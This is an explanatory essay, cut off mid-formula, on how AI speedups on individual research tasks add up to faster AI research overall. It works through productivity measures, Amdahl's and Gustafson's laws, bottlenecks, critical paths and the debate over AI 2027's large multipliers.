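# How AI speedups on research tasks add up to faster AI research

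## What does it mean to say that AI speeds up AI research?

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. The companies that lead this work now use their own models to do part of it. One of them, Anthropic, reported in 2026 that its technical staff estimated a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. But the company estimated that its overall progress was less than twice as fast.

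Both figures can be right. Producing better models depends on everything else a laboratory does as well as the tasks people do each day, so some of the gain on those tasks is lost. The size of that loss matters outside the laboratory too. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), warns that faster progress would leave researchers, executives and policymakers less time to notice new capabilities and respond to them. Anthropic treats pace itself as a danger threshold, asking whether AI help would bring two years of progress in one.

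### From an idea to an adopted improvement

In a typical project, a researcher might suspect that a model would learn more from the same text if it saw the easy passages first.

She has to choose that idea over the others on her list. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) treats finding and ranking ideas as a separate stage of research. It cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on standard tests, in some cases more accurately than human experts. She then needs a program to sort the text, changes to the training software, and bug fixes. AI already does much of this coding. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase.

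When the code is ready, she has to wait in a queue to run it, because the company has a fixed number of chips and other teams want them too. Once the run starts, it may need no attention from her or a good deal. Chan and colleagues note that large experiments have to run across many machines, that someone has to watch for signs of failure, and that the people in charge of the largest runs rely on rules of thumb and step in as problems arise. AI could help with this work, though they see little data so far on how well it does.

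She then analyses the results. AI systems can draw the charts and find patterns across runs, but she decides whether an improvement of half a per cent is real, and may rerun the whole experiment. Colleagues review the code and the conclusion, and a team lead decides whether the idea deserves more chips. If it does, the team tests it at a larger scale, because a trick that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Only an idea that passes all these stages becomes part of the recipe for the next released model. She may also have to return to an earlier stage, such as the code if a chart looks strange, or the queue if a reviewer is sceptical.

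Toner and colleagues sort such work by job title. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprises and divide up the compute (computing power), while research engineers write and debug code, keep experiments running and build datasets. A small qualitative study they cite uses six categories, two of which, communication and studying other people's work, are easy to overlook when describing a single project. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, made a more detailed list of over sixty tasks, each with a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

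The detail matters because AI helps much more with some research tasks than with others. According to Anthropic, Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but still falls well short of them at choosing goals. Researchers call the missing skill "research taste", which means knowing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust.

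The project has four inputs: people, AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), data, and experiment compute, which is the computing power used to try out ideas rather than for the final training run of a released model. These inputs overlap. Agents run on chips too, so running them uses some of the hardware that the company could have given to experiments. To deal with this, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, assumed in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* that the company spends as much on running its AI assistants as on salaries. Agents can also produce data. One company employee at the workshop said he had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new training environments, far more than he could have built himself.

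### Four numbers from one speedup

The *task speedup* is how many times faster one kind of work goes with AI than without it. Suppose the project above takes 20 working days without AI, with 5 spent writing code and 15 on everything else. If agents cut the coding to 1 day, the task speedup for coding is 5.

The *research progress multiplier* is how many times faster research advances with AI help than it would without, at the same date and with the same staff and compute. For example, if a team does equally valuable projects one after another, and each takes 16 days with AI help instead of 20, the multiplier is 20/16, or 1.25.

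*Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods that lets developers reach a given capability with less training compute. According to Toner and colleagues, some companies have begun to track it by how much compute a model needs to reach a fixed training loss, a score for how badly the model predicts its training data. If the team's discoveries would halve this amount every year without AI, then at 1.25 times the pace they would halve it 1.25 times a year, so it would fall by a factor of $2^{1.25} \approx 2.4$ each year instead of 2.

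*Overall AI progress* is growth in model capability from algorithmic progress and larger training runs combined. Suppose the company also doubles the size of its training runs every year, and coding agents don't speed this up because it depends on money and chips. If halving the compute requirement counts as much as doubling the size of a training run, progress is 1 + 1 = 2 doublings a year without AI and 1.25 + 1 = 2.25 with AI, so overall progress is 1.125 times as fast.

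So the same tools in the same team make coding 5 times faster and overall progress 12.5% faster, and a spokesperson could truthfully quote either figure. The numbers are invented, but *My picture of the present in AI* (Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the same steps in the same order. Engineering is only part of the relevant labour. Labour is one input to algorithmic progress, alongside compute for experiments. Algorithmic progress is one component of overall AI progress, to which bigger training runs and more spending on data also contribute. The gain shrinks at each step because AI has sped up one contributor and left the others unchanged.

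The definition of the multiplier includes the phrase "at the same date" because a company's progress can also speed up over time when it hires people, buys chips or has a good idea. Anthropic found that its models' scores on a composite of many benchmarks had recently risen between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it split the trend. That ratio compares two periods, so it doesn't measure how much AI helped. After interviewing the staff involved, Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human research, though it conceded that this was the evidence it was least able to back up in public. The multiplier is hard to measure in general because it compares the actual laboratory with one that has the same people and chips but no AI, which nobody can observe.

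### What "productivity gain" can mean

The fivefold task speedup above came from counting days. When a company asks its staff how much more productive AI makes them, it is much less clear what their answers measure. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), Greenblatt objects that outsiders cannot tell what Anthropic's fourfold figure refers to, and he distinguishes four quantities people might mean.

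- *Serial labour acceleration* is the factor by which all staff would have to work faster, without AI, to match the value of their AI tools. The speed applies to everything they do, meetings and thinking included. If a company would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having everyone work at double speed without them, its serial labour acceleration is 2.
- *Parallel labour acceleration* is the factor by which the staff would have to grow, without AI, to match that same value. The imaginary newcomers have the same mix of skills as the present staff and know the company equally well.
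- *Current work acceleration* is how much slower the company would have been if it had done exactly last week's work without AI.
- The *share of work done by AI* is a proportion, such as the percentage of lines of code that AI wrote.

One workplace can score very differently on each measure. Imagine ten researchers who each work 40 hours a week. Each spends 30 hours on planning, reading results, reviewing and meetings, and 10 hours directing agents. Each researcher's agents produce code that would have taken the researcher 110 hours to write by hand. Without AI, the week's work would therefore have taken each researcher 30 + 110 = 140 hours, which is 3.5 times as long.

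But she would never have done all that work by hand. Only 20 of the 110 hours would have gone to code the project needed. The other 90 would have gone to dashboards, extra charts and tidying, which she asked for because AI made them quick to produce. Those extras are worth about as much to the project as 10 hours of ordinary work. Her week with AI is therefore worth 30 + 20 + 10 = 60 ordinary hours, and a colleague without AI would have to work 1.5 times as fast to match it.

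To match an AI speedup by adding people, a team has to grow by a larger factor than the speedup, because people have to divide the work, explain it to each other and wait for each other's results. For example, a team of ten might have to grow to twenty to match a speedup that is less than twofold.

| Measure | Score for the same team |
|---|---|
| Current work acceleration | 3.5 |
| Parallel labour acceleration | 2 |
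| Serial labour acceleration | 1.5 |
| Share of code written by AI | 90% |

The percentage can mislead readers more than the other measures. When AI does 90% of the work, people are not necessarily ten times as productive, because the remaining 10% may take most of the week. Greenblatt warns that having AI do 90% of the work can be far less useful than having staff who work ten times as fast. He also doubts that anyone can convert a share of lines of code into any of the other measures.

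Current work acceleration misleads in a less obvious way. It measures how much longer people's current work would take without AI, which is the question they naturally ask. The answer overstates how much they have gained because they have rearranged their work around the tools. They do more of the tasks that AI makes faster, and they take on tasks they lack the skill to do themselves. In *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt guesses that this question might draw answers anywhere from 3 to 20 at the leading companies, well above the serial figure for the same engineers.

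Survey answers also depend on which question is asked. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median answer was 3 times when METR asked how much faster AI made them, and between 1.4 and 2 times when it asked, in three different ways, how much more value they produced. One of the value questions asked how many copies of the respondent, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, which is close to parallel labour acceleration for a single worker. METR expected higher answers to this question than to one about how long the respondent alone would have needed to deliver equal value, because copies lose time coordinating, but it found no clear sign of this. Perhaps the respondents' work divides easily, but it seems at least as likely that they did not distinguish between the two questions.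 Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the differences between answers to different questions are more reliable than the size of any one answer.

Adding people to a team differs most from making its members faster when steps have to be done in sequence. Epoch AI gives the example of a robot factory that wants to raise its productivity. No number of extra engineers would have the factory making robots twice as quickly or cheaply ten minutes later, because someone has to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times. If the engineers all worked faster, they would finish their own part of each round sooner. Greenblatt therefore ranks a parallel speedup (from more workers) well below a serial speedup (from faster workers) of the same size.

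Of the four measures, serial labour acceleration comes closest to the research progress multiplier, since it already allows for tasks that AI does not help with and for work of little value, but it still describes only labour. Greenblatt argues that if everyone at a company worked X times faster and the company also had X times the experiment compute, research would go X times faster (he sets aside the tendency of discoveries to get harder, and the difference between more chips and faster ones). AI tools provide only the faster labour, so how much they speed up research depends on how well extra labour can make up for the lack of extra compute.

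### Complements, substitutes and bottlenecks

Two inputs are *substitutes* when more of one can make up for less of the other. For example, the company can use either an agent or some hours of an engineer's time to write the program for sorting text.

Two inputs are *complements* when neither is worth much without the other. For example, an experiment needs both a program and a chip to run it on. If ten programs are ready and the only free chip can run one at a time, an eleventh program adds nothing this week.

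Most pairs of inputs fall between these two cases. A researcher who drops hopeless ideas before they reach the queue saves compute, so her judgement can replace some compute, but not all of it, because somebody eventually has to run the experiment. How well one input replaces the other can also depend on how much of each there is. A little extra judgement may replace many wasted runs, but once those runs are gone, more judgement can't replace any more compute.

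A *bottleneck* is the stage or input that limits the output of the whole, so improving anything else adds little. Suppose a team writes 10 code changes a week and its reviewers can check 12. Writing is the bottleneck. If agents then double the rate of writing to 20, the team finishes 12 changes a week, and another 8 pile up waiting for review. The task speedup is 2, but finished work increases by only 20% because review is now the bottleneck. Speeding up writing further would only add to the backlog. Anthropic describes a similar shift in its own work, where human code review became a new bottleneck as staff produced more code.

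Informed people disagree most about how long bottlenecks last. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, those who expected fast progress tended to see a task AI still struggled with as the next one it would take over, perhaps as soon as someone built better software around the model. Those who expected slow progress replied that the tasks AI has taken over so far are unusually easy to specify and check, so quick success with them only means reaching the next bottleneck sooner. Both camps can explain away a year of contrary evidence, and Toner and colleagues doubt that data will settle the disagreement in advance.

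## How much faster does a project get when only some of its tasks do?

In the hypothetical project above, AI cut the coding from 5 days to 1 and the whole project from 20 days to 16. The same calculation works for any project whose steps follow one another, if we know how long each step takes without AI and how many times faster AI makes it.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes a time $T$ without AI. A fraction $p$ of that time goes to one task, such as coding, and AI makes that task $s$ times faster. The rest of the project still takes $(1-p)T$, while the task itself shrinks from $pT$ to $pT/s$. Dividing the old total by the new one gives the speedup of the whole project, $M$:

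$$M = \frac{T}{(1-p)T + pT/s} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

The length of the project cancels out, so $M$ depends only on the share $p$ and the task speedup $s$. In the 20-day project, coding took a quarter of the time and became 5 times faster, so $M = 1/(0.75 + 0.05) = 1.25$, as before.

This formula is called Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. He argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds up only part of a program, and that the part that must run step by step limits the gain.

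AI usually speeds up several tasks by different amounts. If task $i$ takes a share $p_i$ of the time without AI, and AI makes it $s_i$ times faster, the new total is the sum of all the shortened pieces:

$$M = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i/s_i}$$

The shares must add up to 1. A task that AI doesn't affect has a speedup of 1, and one that it slows down has a speedup below 1.

As the tool for a single task improves, $s$ grows, $p/s$ shrinks towards zero, and the speedup of the whole project approaches $1/(1-p)$. Even a perfect tool for that task can't speed up the project by more than this, because the other tasks still take as long as before.

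| Share of time the task takes | Task 2× faster | Task 5× faster | Task 10× faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 25% | 1.14 | 1.25 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 2.78 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.90 | 4.17 | 6.90 | 20 |

If coding makes up a quarter of a project's time, speeding it up tenfold instead of fivefold barely changes how fast the whole project goes. If AI speeds up 95% of the work, the same change raises the project's overall speedup from about 4x to about 7x. Very large task speedups therefore help much more than moderate ones only when AI speeds up nearly all of the work.

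Here is a hypothetical project with a more realistic mix of work.

| Work | Days without AI | Task speedup | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 5 | 8 |
| Analysis and writing | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| Planning and meetings | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Waiting for runs | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Whole project | 100 | **1.72** | 58 |

If coding took no time, the project would still need 50 days, for a multiplier of 2.0. Halving the wait for runs while coding stayed at 8 days would cut the project to 48 days. So once AI has made coding 5 times faster, a team would gain slightly more from halving the wait than from eliminating the remaining coding time.

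The result also depends heavily on each task's share of the project's time. If coding took 60 of the 100 days, with planning and waiting at 10 each, the same task speedups would give a multiplier of 2.38. If coding took 20 days, with planning and waiting at 30 each, they would give 1.35. Doubling the coding speedup from 5 to 10 in the original project raises the multiplier only from 1.72 to 1.85. A good record of how people spend their time would therefore help more in predicting the multiplier than a more precise estimate of the coding speedup.

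There is a trap in collecting that record, because the formula needs the shares *without* AI. In the example, someone who timed the team after it adopted AI would find that coding took 8 of 58 days, or 14%. Putting 14% into the formula would suggest that coding had never mattered much, when it had in fact taken 40% of the time. Shares that people report while using AI need a different sum. If task $i$ now takes a share $q_i$ of the time, the same work would have taken $q_i s_i$ by hand, so

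$$M = \sum_i q_i s_i$$

For the example, this gives $0.138 \times 5 + 0.172 \times 2 + 0.690 \times 1 = 1.72$, which matches the first calculation. The current work acceleration defined in the last section is the same sum, and it overstates the gain for the same reason.

### How AI researchers spend their time

Interviews from 2024 come closest to giving the share of time each task takes without AI, because coding agents were then too weak to change most people's working week. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), written for Epoch AI, reports hour-long interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers, four of whom had helped develop large language models. The interviewees gave impressions of how they spent their time and kept no logs.

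All eight participants described engineering and debugging as time-consuming. Owen asked what would change if an agent could implement and run well-defined experiments on its own. One participant said it would automate 60% of their time, and another said it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". The first answer implies that a project could go at most 2.5 times faster. If the second means saving 3 days out of 60, the limit is 1.05 times. Five participants leaned towards the first view and three towards the second. They disagreed about how much of their work consists of well-defined experiments, not about how good AI would become, since Owen had stipulated what the agent could do. The sceptics thought research relies on harder, more open-ended implementation.

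How finely one divides the tasks also affects the estimate. One participant guessed that debugging takes about 70% of coding time, if everything after the first failure counts as debugging. Suppose coding takes 40 days of a 100-day project, with 12 days spent writing code and 28 fixing it. A tool described as making coding 5 times faster might speed up all 40 days, which gives a project multiplier of 1.47, or only the writing, which gives 1.11.

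According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), some research staff at leading AI companies now delegate all their coding to AI. But the paper also reports that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Delegating all coding is still some way from the "coding takes no time" case, because people may still have to specify the work, check it and step in when the agent gets stuck.

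Two of Owen's participants described a drawback that would not show up in a record of coding hours. Researchers learn how an experiment works by writing its code, and they use that knowledge to interpret the results. If agents write the code, the researcher may have to study it afterwards. If this extra study cancelled the gain on analysis and writing in the hypothetical project, those tasks would take 20 days instead of 10, and the multiplier would fall from 1.72 to 1.47, even though coding would still be 5 times faster.

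The second set of interviews allows a rough calculation of time shares, though it doesn't report them. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies, held in March 2024. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee and that each copy thought 30 times as fast, while compute kept growing at its usual rate. Each researcher then picked a real project that had lasted at least a month and estimated how much faster it would have gone.

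Running Amdahl's law backwards turns these estimates into shares. If a fraction $f$ of the project can't go any faster and everything else goes 30 times faster, then $M = 1/(f + (1-f)/30)$, which rearranges to

$$f = \frac{1/M - 1/30}{1 - 1/30}$$

| Researcher | Estimated speedup of the project | Implied share of time that can't shrink |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 66% |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 48% to 7% |
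| 3 | 8 to 11 | 9% to 6% |
| 4 | 10 | 7% |
| 5 | No estimate | – |

The implied shares differ by a factor of about ten. Most of the researchers said the main obstacle was how long experiments take to run, so $f$ is mostly time spent waiting for experiments to finish. Runs may take a larger share of time today than these figures imply, because some of the researchers expected AI to avoid many wasted runs as well as work faster. The answers probably differ partly because the researchers had different projects in mind. Forethought notes that coding time makes up most of the cost of small experiments, so someone who works on small models would expect more from faster labour than someone who works on large ones. The interviewers found their five participants through professional contacts, and think the answers best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress.

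Larger surveys cover software developers in general. *The AI-Native Developer*, which draws on surveys of 484 and 860 developers, puts writing code at roughly 14% of the working week. Meetings take about 13%, debugging and security work about 11% each, system design 9% and code review 6%. *The gap between developers' ideal and actual workdays*, a newsletter summary by DX, a company that sells tools for measuring developers' work, gives similar figures of 11% for coding, 9% for debugging and 12% for meetings and other communication.

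DX (2026) attributes to Microsoft the finding that developers spend 14% of their week coding, and concludes that coding was never really the bottleneck. That follows only if AI had not yet shortened the coding when developers answered. If coding takes 14% of the week without AI, making it 5 times faster makes the whole week's work 1.13 times as fast. If AI had already made coding 5 times faster, the same work would once have taken $0.86 + 0.14 \times 5 = 1.56$ weeks, and coding would have filled 45% of that time. For these developers, the speedup AI had already provided was probably somewhere between none and fivefold, but we can't tell how large it was from an average of 14%.

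*Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) breaks down the time one researcher spent on a whole project done with AI agents, which took about 80 hours over ten days and involved generating and testing exam questions. Agents wrote all the content, but building and operating the software pipeline still took 52.5% of the researcher's time, and collecting and formatting data took another 12.5%. Framing the problem, designing the evaluation and interpreting results took the remaining 35%. Engineering was still the largest item after heavy automation, so better tools could have helped a good deal more. This is a single case, though, and the work was very different from training a large model.

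The table below applies a fivefold speedup to each of these shares. The researcher on the exam-question project already had AI help, so there the speedup is on top of that help. The other rows assume the reported shares describe work done without AI.

| Source and type of work | Share of time | Multiplier at 5× | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owen, optimistic participant: well-defined experiments | 60% | 1.92 | 2.50 |
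| Owen, sceptical participant: the same, taken as 3 days in 60 | 5% | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| *The AI-Native Developer*: writing code | 14% | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| *The AI-Native Developer*: writing code and debugging | 25% | 1.25 | 1.33 |
| DX: writing code | 11% | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| *Orchestrating LLM Agents*: pipeline engineering | 52.5% | 1.72 | 2.11 |

Making some tasks five times faster thus makes a project anywhere from barely faster to nearly twice as fast. None of these sources measured how staff at a leading AI company spend their time, so the range reflects outsiders' uncertainty more than real differences between laboratories. Owen suggested recording researchers' screens, which would give much better estimates of the share of time each task takes.

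Transcripts of people working with coding agents can't replace a record of all their work, because they leave out everything people do without the agents. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) warns that the time saved on tasks people do with AI is larger than the overall gain, partly because people use AI only where they expect it to help. If agents made some tasks 10 times faster, but those tasks took only 30% of people's time without AI, their work as a whole would go $1/(0.70 + 0.03) = 1.37$ times as fast.

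### Hours worked and elapsed time

Amdahl's law adds up the times of steps done one after another, but in a real project some steps overlap. While a model trains, one person can write tests and another can plan the next experiment. The finishing date depends on the *critical path*, the longest chain of tasks in which each has to wait for the one before. Shortening a task on that chain brings the finish forward until another chain becomes the longest. Speeding up other tasks saves work but doesn't bring the finish forward.

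Suppose two researchers want to test a new training method, and the test needs a training run of several weeks. AI makes their two coding tasks, B and D, 5 times faster.

| Task | Can start after | Weeks without AI | Weeks with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Plan the experiment | – | 1 | 1 |
| B. Write the training code | A | 2 | 0.4 |
| C. Train the model | B | 4 | 4 |
| D. Build tests for the model | A | 3 | 0.6 |
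| E. Analyse the results | C and D | 1 | 1 |

Two chains lead from the plan to the results:

- A → B → C → E takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 1 = 8 weeks.
- A → D → E takes 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 weeks.

The first chain is the critical path, so the project takes 8 weeks. With AI it takes 1 + 0.4 + 4 + 1 = 6.4 weeks, which is 1.25 times as fast.

A survey of the researchers' hours would show a much larger speedup. The training run needs no supervision, so the researchers do 7 weeks of work in total, 5 of them coding. With AI they do 3 weeks of work, which makes them 2.33 times as productive by this measure, although the result arrives only 1.25 times as fast. Speeding up only the tests would save 2.4 weeks of work, but the project would still take 8 weeks because the tests would be ready long before the model even without AI.

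A shorter training run can change the critical path. If the model trained in 1 week, both chains would take 5 weeks. Writing only the training code faster would then save no time, because the team would still be waiting for the tests. Making both coding tasks 5 times faster would cut the project to 3.4 weeks, a multiplier of 1.47. This is one reason to expect coding agents to speed up small experiments more than large ones.

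The 4 weeks of work that AI saves in the original project are still useful if the researchers can spend them on something else. If people are the only scarce input, the team could eventually finish 2.33 times as many projects. But if training runs already fill the company's chips, the team could finish no more than before, because of queues, as a later section explains. In either case, a follow-up project that depends on the first result has to wait for it.

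*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) timed three AI agents that took research projects from start to finish. Their runs averaged 4.1, 6.8 and 13.0 hours, and the experiment stage took 67% to 83% of that time. If everything else took no time, the projects would go only about 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast. But better agents might also shorten the experiment stage, since only part of it is waiting for chips and some of the longest runs came from agents repeatedly reworking their experiments.

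In chip design, too, faster drafting doesn't speed up the whole project equally. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) separates the time to produce a candidate design, the time to show that it meets the requirements, and the time to manufacture or test it physically. These periods overlap, so producing candidates faster may only leave the project waiting on the other two. Wang cites a software vendor's claim of up to a fiftyfold speedup in one part of the design process, and notes that the company wouldn't necessarily deliver the chip fifty times sooner. The paper argues from how the stages depend on each other and reports no measurements of its own, but the same reasoning applies to AI research, where a training run can't start until the code works and has to finish before anyone can analyse it.

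### Can progress go a thousand times faster?

The multipliers so far have been small, but those in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in 2025, are far larger. It estimates how much AI speeds up AI research at a series of milestones: 5 times with a "superhuman coder", 25 times with a "superhuman AI researcher", 250 times with a "superintelligent AI researcher", and eventually 2,000 times. On the scenario's median estimates, people working without AI tools or additional compute would need well over a century to reach superintelligence, but the multipliers compress most of that work into a few years.

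Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, objected in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) that such speedups are possible only if AI accelerates almost every detail of the work. Besides designing and running experiments, developers collect and clean data, build evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety. He expected some of these to be much harder to automate than others.

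He illustrated the argument with numbers in a reply to a reader. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the workload. AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but gives little help with the last 10. Those 10 make up at least 1% of the work, so even if the other 190 took no time, progress could be at most $1/0.01 = 100$ times as fast.

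The limit of 100 is generous because it is based on the smallest possible share of work for the slow activities. If all 200 activities took equal time, the last 10 would make up 5% of the work and the limit would be 20. If AI also made the 40 middling activities only 10 times faster, the multiplier would be about 14. But these figures depend on how much of the work AI would leave almost untouched, which nobody has measured. Even with Newman's own numbers, the argument rules out multipliers of 250 and 2,000 but not 5 or 25.

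The reader had suggested that Amdahl's law might favour AI instead, because human research might be slow due to one crucial activity that people are very bad at and AI will be good at. Speeding up that activity would then speed up nearly everything. This is consistent with the formula if the activity takes up most of the time. Newman replied that no single activity of this kind holds up human research, and challenged the reader to name one.

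Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whose definitions appear in the last section, gave a stronger reply, arguing that Newman had misunderstood the milestones. A superhuman AI researcher, as the scenario defines it, can do everything the best human researcher does, but faster and in many copies. If it is only as good as people at the 10 awkward activities but does them 30 times as fast, they take 0.033% of the project's original time instead of 1%. That raises the ceiling on the overall speedup from 100 times to 3,000. Any remaining limit would have to come from something other than labour, mainly the compute available for experiments.

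This works only if AI matches people at every activity. Newman answered that for some time AI systems may be so bad at certain tasks that running them faster or making more copies won't help. For example, if they choose experiments badly, a company gains little from thousands of fast copies, and people still have to choose the experiments. Greenblatt agreed that this could happen, but said that such systems would not yet have reached the milestone. Their disagreement had shifted from what an AI with no serious gaps could do to how long it would take to build one.

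Another reply is that better work in one area can make up for slow work in another. The scenario had already addressed Newman's objection with an example in which implementing experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up at all. Amdahl's law would limit the overall speedup to 2x. But if AI chose much better experiments, researchers would learn more from each one, and the pace of progress could still more than double.

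The example is sound, because Amdahl's law assumes that the team does a fixed list of work, and better choices shorten the list. If each experiment became $v$ times as valuable, the multiplier would be

$$M = \frac{v}{\sum_i p_i/s_i}$$

With $v = 3$, progress would triple even if nothing went faster. The time shares from the interviews don't measure this effect. Six of Owen's eight participants called planning and choosing hypotheses extremely important, yet this work seemed to take little of their time. A tool that made the plans better could improve the whole project, while one that only sped up planning would save a few days.

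Newman accepted that better choices could compensate for some slow steps, but doubted that they could compensate for all of them, since AI research has many different parts and progress isn't simply the number of experiments multiplied by their quality. For example, if nobody can reliably judge a model's creative writing, better experiments elsewhere won't fix that. He also expected AI to learn to choose experiments well after it had learned to implement them. One of the scenario's authors expected a shorter gap, citing early signs that AI could automate some research judgement. Slow steps matter more for larger multipliers, because a team can reach 2 by working around one of them but would have to work around nearly all of them to reach 2,000.

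In a follow-up post, Newman conceded that he had misread the milestones. He had thought "superhuman AI researcher" meant an AI that excels at what people with that job title do, but the authors meant one that excels at nearly everything involved in producing better models. He withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone, but thought he might have to allow more time for reaching the milestones, because the broader definition made them harder. He still found the largest multipliers hard to accept, but admitted that his intuition might be wrong. Greenblatt thought that the scenario's multipliers were too high and that its estimates of the time people would need without AI were somewhat too long.

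The concession covers only AI that can do every part of the job. Amdahl's law still applies to tools that help a great deal with coding and little with other work. Newman wanted a complete account of what goes into building a new model so that he could calculate the effect of such tools. Epoch AI's list of research tasks is a first attempt at one, and it includes work that a description of a single experiment would omit, such as keeping large computing clusters running. But the list doesn't record how much time each task takes, so we can't yet tell from it whether the part that AI barely helps is 1% of the work or 40%.

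## What happens when researchers use the saved time to do more or different work?

Amdahl's law compares how long the same piece of work takes with and without AI. But researchers who finish their coding early usually use the time to run another experiment, try more settings, or build a tool they have wanted for months. Their gain then depends on how valuable the extra work is.

### Gustafson's reply to Amdahl

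Computer scientists met the same problem when they began building machines with many processors. In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, John Gustafson (1988) reported results from a 1,024-processor machine at Sandia National Laboratories. In three physics simulations, the part that had to run step by step took between 0.4% and 0.8% of the time. For those shares, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of about 110 to 200, but Gustafson's group reported 1,016 to 1,021.

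Gustafson's explanation was that people use a bigger machine to solve a bigger problem rather than finish the old one sooner. A physicist simulating waves might use a finer grid and wait just as long for the answer. The processors can share most of the added calculation, while steps such as loading the program take no longer than before. He therefore kept the running time fixed and asked how long a single processor would have needed for the larger problem.

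We can ask the same about a researcher. If she now spends a share $p$ of her time on a task that AI makes $s$ times faster, one week of her work would have taken this many weeks without AI:

$$M = (1-p) + p\,s$$

Here $p$ is the share *after* she adopts the tool. This is the sum $\sum q_i s_i$ from the last section, with only one task sped up.

Suppose a researcher used to spend 2 days of a 5-day week coding and 3 days on everything else, and AI makes coding 5 times faster. If she does the same work as before, the coding takes 0.4 days and the whole week's work takes 3.4 days, so she is 5/3.4 = 1.47 times as fast. If she instead keeps coding for 2 days a week, she produces code that would have taken 10 days without AI. Together with the other 3 days, her week's work would have taken 13 days without AI, so Gustafson's formula gives a speedup of 13/5 = 2.6.

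Gustafson presented his results as a challenge to Amdahl's law, but *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* (Shi, 1996) showed that the two formulas agree if the serial share of the running time is measured on a single processor for Amdahl's law and on the parallel machine for Gustafson's. Gustafson measured his 0.4% to 0.8% on the parallel machine. On a single processor, the same serial steps would have taken less than 0.001% of the running time for the enlarged problem, and with that share Amdahl's law also predicts a speedup of over 1,000.

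So the speedups of 1.47 and 2.6 are both correct, but for different amounts of work. The physicists presumably wanted the finer grid, but it is less clear that a researcher wants five times as much code.

### A lower and an upper bound

Under two assumptions, the value of her work must have risen by a factor of at least 1.47 and at most 2.6, although neither number is itself a measure of that value. The first assumption is that she always chooses the most valuable mix of work, given how long each task takes. The second is constant returns, meaning that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much.

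*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves this with an argument that economists also use to measure the cost of living. With AI, the researcher could do her old mix of work 1.47 times over in a week. If she chooses a different mix, it must be worth at least 1.47 times as much as the old one. Without AI, she could have done the new mix at 5/13 of its scale in a week. She chose the old mix, so it was worth at least 5/13 as much as the new one. The new mix is therefore worth at most 13/5 = 2.6 times as much as the old.

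The bounds on the gain in value move further apart as the task speedup grows. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends half the day writing documents and half writing code changes. If AI doubles the speed of coding, the gain lies between 1.33 and 1.5. If AI makes coding 5 times faster and the engineer still spends half the day on it, the gain lies between 1.67 and 3.

Both assumptions can fail. People choose their work based on how much they think AI helps, and they can be wrong. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about as much. People may also use a tool to get better at it, or because they enjoy it. METR concedes that such behavior could even put the two bounds in the wrong order. Constant returns are doubtful too, because a team that runs twice as many experiments of every kind may learn less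 than twice as much if some overlap.

### How easily one task replaces another

Where the gain falls between the bounds depends on how well extra code can replace other work. A researcher might write a script that tries ten settings instead of spending a day working out which one is best, but extra code can't make up for a badly chosen question.

Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ (sigma). If coding becomes 1% faster relative to other work, a researcher who divides her time well will raise her ratio of code to other output by about σ%. At σ = 0, she needs the two in fixed proportions, so the ratio never changes. The higher σ is, the more the ratio rises.

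Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, derives a formula that covers all these cases. Suppose she completes an amount $x_i$ of each task $i$, and $a_i$ is a weight for how much the task matters. The value of her work is

$$Y = \left(\sum_i a_i\, x_i^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

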